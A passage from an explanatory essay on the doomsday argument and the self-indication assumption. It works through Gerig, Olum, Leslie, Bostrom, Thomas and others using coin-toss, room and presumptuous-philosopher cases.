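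Gerig agreed with the conclusion but found a mistake in the derivation. Knobe and colleagues had used the same symbol for a randomly selected civilization being short-lived and for our own being short-lived. Gerig proposed comparing theories about how common short-lived civilizations are and updating each theory's probability.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, worked out the mathematics on this basis. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that are long-lived, and suppose each has R times as many people as a short-lived one. The chance that a randomly chosen person lives as early as we do is 1/(1 + f(R − 1)). This is 1 if no civilizations are long-lived and 1/R if all are.

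The result depends on how probable you thought each value of f was to begin with. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that our civilization will be long-lived starts at a half. If R is one million, taking birth rank into account reduces that chance to about 7%, whereas the original doomsday argument would reduce it to about one in a million.

The fall is so much smaller because the fraction can take intermediate values. After the update, f is about equally likely to lie in each of the six tenfold ranges between one in a million and 100%, such as 1% to 10% or 10% to 100%. The highest range therefore has about a sixth of the probability, which accounts for most of the remaining 7%.

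The original argument returns if all civilizations must share the same fate. The fraction is then either 0 or 1, and many civilizations give no more protection than one. In the example of two human races, this would remove the middle row of the table.

Gerig and colleagues also show how quickly the prospects worsen as civilizations face more threats. They assume that the threats are independent and that, for each one, every survival rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. With R still at one million, the chance of a long future falls from 25% to about 1% if there are two threats, and from about 3% to roughly one in 5,000 if there are five.

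The answer is even more sensitive when the number of threats is unknown. In one calculation, half of all civilizations survive each threat, and the probability of many threats falls rapidly, like the tail of a bell curve. The chance of a long future falls from roughly 40% to 2%. In another, the probability of many threats declines more slowly, by a quarter for each extra threat. With R at one billion, the chance falls from 40% to about four in a million. (The paper prints the starting figure as 0.8, but its formula gives 0.4.) The starting estimates are almost the same, but the results differ by a factor of thousands because birth rank greatly increases the weight of unlikely hypotheses on which almost nobody survives. For example, if you think there is one chance in a million that only a billionth of civilizations grow large, your chance of a long future can be no higher than about one in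 a thousand.

The 7% comes from one convenient choice of prior, and nobody has observed another civilization that could help to choose a better one, so it is not a forecast. Olum also notes, in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, that for most people to live in small civilizations like ours, the fraction that grow large might have to be below one in a billion. The universal argument may imply that almost all civilizations are short-lived, but it does not explain why, and it is hard to imagine wars or natural disasters stopping all but one in a billion.

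Dieks's correction would cancel the universal argument too, because a universe full of long-lived civilizations has more people. Gerig and colleagues set this possibility aside because they disagreed among themselves about the self-indication assumption.

In the 2012 paper, Gerig argued that the universal argument could hold even for someone who treats existing people as a random selection from possible people. Gerig assumed that the number of possible people is finite, though enormous. If the universe contains so many civilizations that practically every possible person exists somewhere, your existence is almost certain whether those civilizations are small or large, so it does almost nothing to offset the evidence from your early birth rank. Gerig acknowledged that the argument fails if the people who exist are always far fewer than the people who could have existed.

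## One population, its size decided by a coin toss

Leslie and Dieks disagree when only one population will ever exist and you don't know its size. Counting everyone in both groups no longer settles the question, because the people in one of them may never exist. Dieks's correction then needs a principle to justify it, which Bostrom called the self-indication axiom in 1996 and later the self-indication assumption (SIA). He defined it as the claim that being an observer gives you "some reason to believe that the world contains many observers".

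"Some reason" is too weak to cancel the doomsday shift exactly, which takes the full strength of Dieks's correction, as Bostrom spelled out in 2002. Bostrom also thought the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) lacked support. In 1996 he wrote that Dieks "did not seriously attempt to give independent motivation" for it, and by 2002 he suspected that the best thing about it was that it cancels the shift. Someone who accepts SIA only because it defeats the doomsday argument is begging the question.

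### Ten people or a thousand

Leslie and Bostrom both discussed a case that isolates the disagreement, and the numbers used here are Olum's. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody else exists, and nobody can see into another room. You know all this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How probable is heads?

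| | Leslie and Bostrom | Olum |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, before you see your room number | 1/2 | 10/1010, about 0.01 |
| Chance of a room from 1 to 10 if heads | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a room from 1 to 10 if tails | 1/100 | 1/100 |
| Heads, after you see your room number | about 0.99 | 1/2 |

Both sides apply Bayes's rule correctly and differ only about the first row. Leslie and Bostrom start from the chance of the coin. Olum counts all 1,010 people whom God might create, and treats them as he would if they all existed. (His text gives heads a probability of 0.99 at this stage, which must be a slip for tails.)

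Olum finds the starting figure of 1/2 odd for several reasons. Suppose tails would produce ten billion people and heads some known number *N*. If *N* is zero, you can exist only if the coin landed tails. Olum's method makes the probability of heads shrink smoothly toward zero as *N* does, whereas Leslie's keeps it at 1/2 down to *N* = 1 and then drops it to zero at *N* = 0. Leslie could reply that the drop is in the right place, since only *N* = 0 would leave nobody to wonder about the coin.

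Olum's chimpanzee example is harder to rebut. Suppose that after tails, rooms 11 to 1,000 hold chimpanzees, and you know that you are human. Olum's answer is still 1/2. On Leslie and Bostrom's method, the answer is 0.99 if chimpanzees belong in the reference class and 1/2 if they don't. Their answer therefore depends on how clever chimpanzees are, even though you already know that you aren't one.

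### Two ways to fill the rooms

Olum compares two experiments to decide which starting figure is right. In both, each volunteer sits alone in a waiting room while an experimenter tosses a fair coin.

- **Random draw.** The experimenter takes ten volunteers at random after heads and a thousand after tails. If she takes you, tails has a probability of 0.99. A room number of ten or lower brings it back to 1/2.
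- **Guaranteed place.** She takes you whatever happens, along with nine others after heads or 999 others after tails, and gives you a random room. Being taken tells you nothing, so heads starts at 1/2. A room number of ten or lower raises it to 0.99.

Olum thinks everyone can agree on these answers, and the question is which experiment resembles God's coin toss. He chooses the random draw because everyone in it can reason in the same way. In the other experiment you are guaranteed a place, but the experimenter can't guarantee everyone a place. Heads leaves room for only ten people, so at most nine others can have the same guarantee as you, and after tails at least 990 of the people in the rooms had none. Nobody has such a guarantee in God's coin toss. Olum says that to claim one, you would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin landed.

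This is a good argument against using the guaranteed place as a model, but it doesn't show that the random draw is a good model. The volunteers who miss out in the random draw correspond to the immaterial souls that Leslie refused to believe in. He can say that neither experiment fits, since nobody is waiting when God tosses the coin and God promises nobody a place. Everyone God creates can say that they would not be asking the question if they didn't exist, so this reasoning doesn't single anyone out either.

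Olum anticipates part of this reply. He says that volunteers in numbered rooms can also observe that the experimenter must have taken them, and that this doesn't change the odds in the random draw. But a volunteer could have experienced not being taken, while nobody could experience not being created.

Bostrom described a case in which SIA would be correct. A heavenly messenger picks a possible observer at random, checks whether that observer exists, and reports back to an angel. The angel could have heard that the observer did not exist, but you could never have learned that about yourself. In 1996 Bostrom followed the philosopher Derek Parfit in making the same point in terms of coincidence, which requires two independent things. You and a low birth rank can coincide, but you and your existence cannot, because only people who exist can pick themselves as the sample.

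### One toss and many

Leslie agrees with Olum that the odds should be nearly even if God tosses the coin many times, but he thinks a single toss is different. Olum quotes him as saying that in such cases "we must reject the intuition" that probabilities should match the bets that would win most over endless repetitions. Olum objects that something is wrong with a method whose odds differ so much from the odds at which a person should bet.

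To show the size of the difference with an invented bet, suppose everyone in rooms 1 to 10 stakes $90 to win $10 if the coin landed heads. If the probability of heads is 0.99, each bet gains $9 on average. But over a hundred tosses, about 500 people in those rooms would win $10 and about 500 would lose $90, for an average loss of $40. Even with one toss, ten people hold the bet whichever way the coin lands, so an onlooker should expect them to lose money on average.

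However, the result depends on what you count. If people in rooms 1 to 10 guess heads and the rest guess tails, everyone is right after heads and 99% are right after tails. Someone who cares about the share of people who are right should guess as Leslie does. Bostrom made a similar point in 1996 about the claim that SIA gives the largest number of people a true belief, and added that other people's success has no bearing on what you should believe. For example, a king might decide to give his subjects true beliefs if he finds that you expect his first child to be a son, and false ones if you expect a daughter, but this wouldn't make a son more likely.

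Bostrom also showed that Leslie had misidentified when the answer is 1/2. Suppose a thousand people already exist, and one coin toss adds either one person or ten. If you know that the toss created you, you should favour ten by almost 10 to 1, because people created by the toss would make up about 1% of the larger total and 0.1% of the smaller. The answer can therefore differ from 1/2 even with a single toss. It depends on how many people exist regardless of the toss, and 1/2 is safe only if there are none.

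Olum points out that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, and every outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality, a single quantum coin toss would create both groups of people. The danger to humanity would then seem to depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics. In their 2003 reply to Olum, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković welcomed this dependence as a possible way to test the interpretations. Suppose a theory gives a world with 10^50 observers a probability of 10^-30, and otherwise predicts a world with only 10^10. If there is only one history, we should be astonished to find ourselves in the crowded world, but if both worlds exist, we should expect to be there because it contains nearly all observers.

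Olum's procedures also suggest why Leslie thought that indeterminism weakened the doomsday argument. Suppose the experimenter fills rooms 1 to 10 first. The person in room 10 then calls a coin toss, and the experimenter fills the other 990 rooms only if the call is wrong. To guarantee you a place and give you an equal chance of being in each room she fills, she would have to know the result before filling the first ten rooms, which is impossible if the coin is truly undetermined. Humanity is in a similar position if some future chance event will decide its total size, since the early people already exist when it happens.

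### Small and large universes

Leslie's objections to SIA include a case from astronomy. L. S. Marochnik had suggested that planets form only around stars near a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, where stars orbit at the same rate as the spiral arms. If he had proposed this before anyone knew the Sun's position, and astronomers had then found the Sun close to that distance, Leslie thinks the finding would have strongly supported the theory. He thinks SIA wrongly cancels that support.

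Suppose that a rival theory puts planets everywhere and so implies 100 times as many observers, and that the two theories are otherwise equally credible. SIA makes the odds 100 to 1 against Marochnik before anyone locates the Sun. The Sun's position is 100 times more probable on his theory, so the discovery only brings the odds back to even. Without SIA, the odds would start even and the discovery would move them to 100 to 1 in his favour.

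Olum replies that the discovery still supports the theory, since it raises the theory's probability from about 1% to 50%. He compares the case with a universe in which half the galaxies have planets everywhere and half have them only in the special place. Someone who lives in the special place is equally likely to be in either kind of galaxy. He admits that the result for theories is "quite counterintuitive". Leslie can accept Olum's reasoning about galaxies and still reject it for theories, because all the galaxies exist but only one of the theories is true.

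According to Bostrom, one of Leslie's favourite objections was that SIA makes an infinite population certain. If an infinite population has any probability above zero, weighting by the number of observers raises that probability to one. A person in the amnesia chamber would have to accept this even if they knew that the process producing observers was extremely unlikely to produce infinitely many. Hanson protested in 1998 that a probability of one isn't the same as certainty, and Bostrom answered that it was still "a heavy conclusion". In 1996 Bostrom had thought the objection serious but not conclusive, partly because infinity causes trouble throughout probability theory. By 2002 he counted it among his reasons to reject SIA.

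His best-known objection is the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories left, equally supported by the evidence, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment to choose between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable. The doomsday shift can't cancel this, since nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the cosmos. Monton responded with a doomsday argument that requires no knowledge of birth rank, but Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, argued that it fails.

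Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally likely, but suggests that they may not. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you will probably refuse, which suggests you put the chance of payment below 10%. You would also refuse if he promised $10 million, so you must think that promise far less credible. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should likewise fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the philosopher's trillion-to-one preference for the larger universe.

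Bostrom and Ćirković found the analogy weak. Scientists prefer theories with few independent assumptions, but cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in enormous amounts of space and matter. They also changed the story so that the two theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree by a factor of a trillion about how densely observers fill it, so a penalty for size makes no difference. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the crowded theory and loses when the experiment favours the sparse one. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, so its result lowers the philosopher's odds against the sparse theory only from a trillion to one to a million to one. The philosopher therefore bets on the crowded theory again. A penalty on the number of observers would prevent this, but it would cancel SIA everywhere and bring back the doomsday argument.

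The second bet is less foolish than it looks if you treat possible observers like actual ones. If both universes existed, experimenters in the crowded one who had seen a misleading result would outnumber all the experimenters in the sparse one by a million to one. Most people still find the bet absurd, which is a strong reason to think possible observers should not count like actual ones. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, also examined several arguments for SIA and found them all flawed or inconclusive.

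The problem persists in recent astronomy. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes a conflict between SIA, which leads us to expect a crowded universe, and our failure to see any other civilizations. A supporter of SIA therefore needs something that suppresses observers, and the paper suggests destructive "infections." *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) reports a similar bias toward populous universes in full non-indexical conditioning, a method that updates on the existence of someone with exactly your experiences without asking which person you are. This method does not invoke SIA by name, but it evidently still faces the presumptuous philosopher problem.

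### A hundred royal flushes

*Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024), a paper in *Synthese*, argues instead that rejecting SIA leads to worse presumption. In its example, a machine will ensure a future with more people than Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits, unless the next 100 hands in a certain poker game are all royal flushes. For five-card hands dealt from a full deck, the chance of that is about one in 10^581. But the chance of being among the first 110 billion people out of Graham's number is smaller still. If you start from the ordinary chances and apply the doomsday shift, you should be almost certain that all 100 hands will be royal flushes.

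Bostrom himself had described a similar case, in which Adam and Eve resolve to have a child, and through it billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. By the reasoning of the doomsday argument, Adam can relax and expect the deer to appear. Bostrom accepted this, but added that the plan would not cause the deer to appear and that probabilistic reasoning sometimes misleads people in unusual circumstances. The 2024 paper replies that the objection is about what Adam ought to believe, whether or not he turns out to be right.

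Ćirković suggested that people in such situations should instead expect not to carry out their plan, so Adam should doubt that he will ever have the child. The 2024 paper responds with a less extravagant device, which will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 is 47. If humanity faces few other threats and would otherwise grow to a thousand times its present total, the doomsday shift raises the probability of 47 from 2% to about 95%. This version of the case is the most damaging because it needs neither magic nor unimaginable numbers.

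SIA avoids these predictions by cancelling the doomsday shift, but it has equally strange implications about the past. If a poker game a century ago would have made the universe infinite only if the players drew many royal flushes, someone who accepts SIA should conclude that they did. The author defends this as ordinary inference from present evidence, like believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. That comparison works only if your existence is the same kind of evidence as a historical record, which Leslie denies.

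The paper's title also overstates what its cases establish. Bostrom and Ćirković reject both SIA and the doomsday argument by letting the reference class change with what you know, so Adam need not compare himself with the same people before and after learning that he is the first man. The author replies that this ignores plain evidence, since being first is certain if there are few people and improbable if there are many. A more effective reply is that the self-sampling assumption has its own presumptuous philosopher, who would dismiss solid archaeological evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans because so many earlier people would make us surprisingly late.

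The author also offers a direct argument for SIA. Suppose there is a vast number of eggs, and either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, you should favour the hypothesis that they all hatch. That would clearly be right if everyone had spent a few seconds in their egg thinking about the odds, and the author says it can't matter whether they did. So the same reasoning should be right without any eggs.

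Leslie could accept everything up to the last step. The eggs are the waiting candidates that he said the human case lacks. Whether the candidates think matters far less than whether they exist. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* therefore strengthens the case against the doomsday argument, but its positive argument for SIA still depends on something very like waiting souls.

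### Starting from the chance of the coin

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, reaches Olum's answers without treating your existence as evidence. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which your degree of belief in an event should usually match its known chance. Thomas argues that the principle applies directly when your evidence picks out exactly one person, at one time, in each possible outcome.

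If you learn that you are in room 7, you should give heads a probability of 1/2, because there is one person in room 7 whichever way the coin lands. The same reasoning applies if there is an even chance that the total number of humans will be 100 billion or 100 quadrillion. Someone who learns that they are the 70 billionth human should give early extinction a probability of 1/2.

Before you know your room number, your evidence fits ten people after heads and a thousand after tails, so the principle doesn't apply directly. But you can work backwards from what you might learn:

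1. Choose one room after heads and one after tails, for example room 3 after heads and room 800 after tails.
2. If you learned that you were in one of these two positions, your evidence would pick out one person in each outcome, and you should give each position a probability of 1/2.
3. You must therefore consider them equally probable beforehand.
4. The same holds for every such pair, so all 1,010 positions are equally probable. Ten of them follow heads, which gives heads a probability of 10/1010.

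Thomas generalizes this into a rule he calls Proportionality. The probability that you have some feature is the expected number of people in your situation who have it, divided by the expected number of people in your situation. The expected number of people is 5 from heads and 500 from tails, so the probability of heads is 5/505, or about 1%. If you know you are in one of the first ten rooms, the expected number is 5 from each outcome, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

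This derivation does not assume that possible people are waiting to be born, an idea Thomas distrusts as much as Leslie does. Thomas criticizes what Bartha and Hitchcock called a "just-so story", in which the actual population is randomly selected from a stock of possible people. Even if the story were true, he says, you might know without any evidence that you exist, and you could then infer nothing from your existence about how many others exist.

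Leslie would have to reply that the coin's known chance applies only before you learn your room number, and that a low number is then evidence about how the coin landed. Lewis said something similar about Sleeping Beauty, who in his view has special evidence about the coin once she learns that it is Monday. Thomas answers that people normally apply known chances while knowing who they are and what time it is. A principle that worked only for people who didn't know where they were in the world would be of little use. This argument is the most convincing defence of Dieks's conclusion, and it makes precise what Dieks later said about ordinary estimates of danger.

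It applies to fewer cases than SIA because it requires objective chances, which rival theories of physics don't usually have. Thomas suggests extending it by supposing that when scientists judge possibilities equally likely, they already take their own place in the world for granted. Extra people would then make a larger universe more probable only if their evidence matched yours. If a long future consisted of a million widely separated copies of the 100 billion people in a short one, you could not tell which copy you were in. Thomas accepts that you should then be extremely confident of the long future, however far your telescopes can see.
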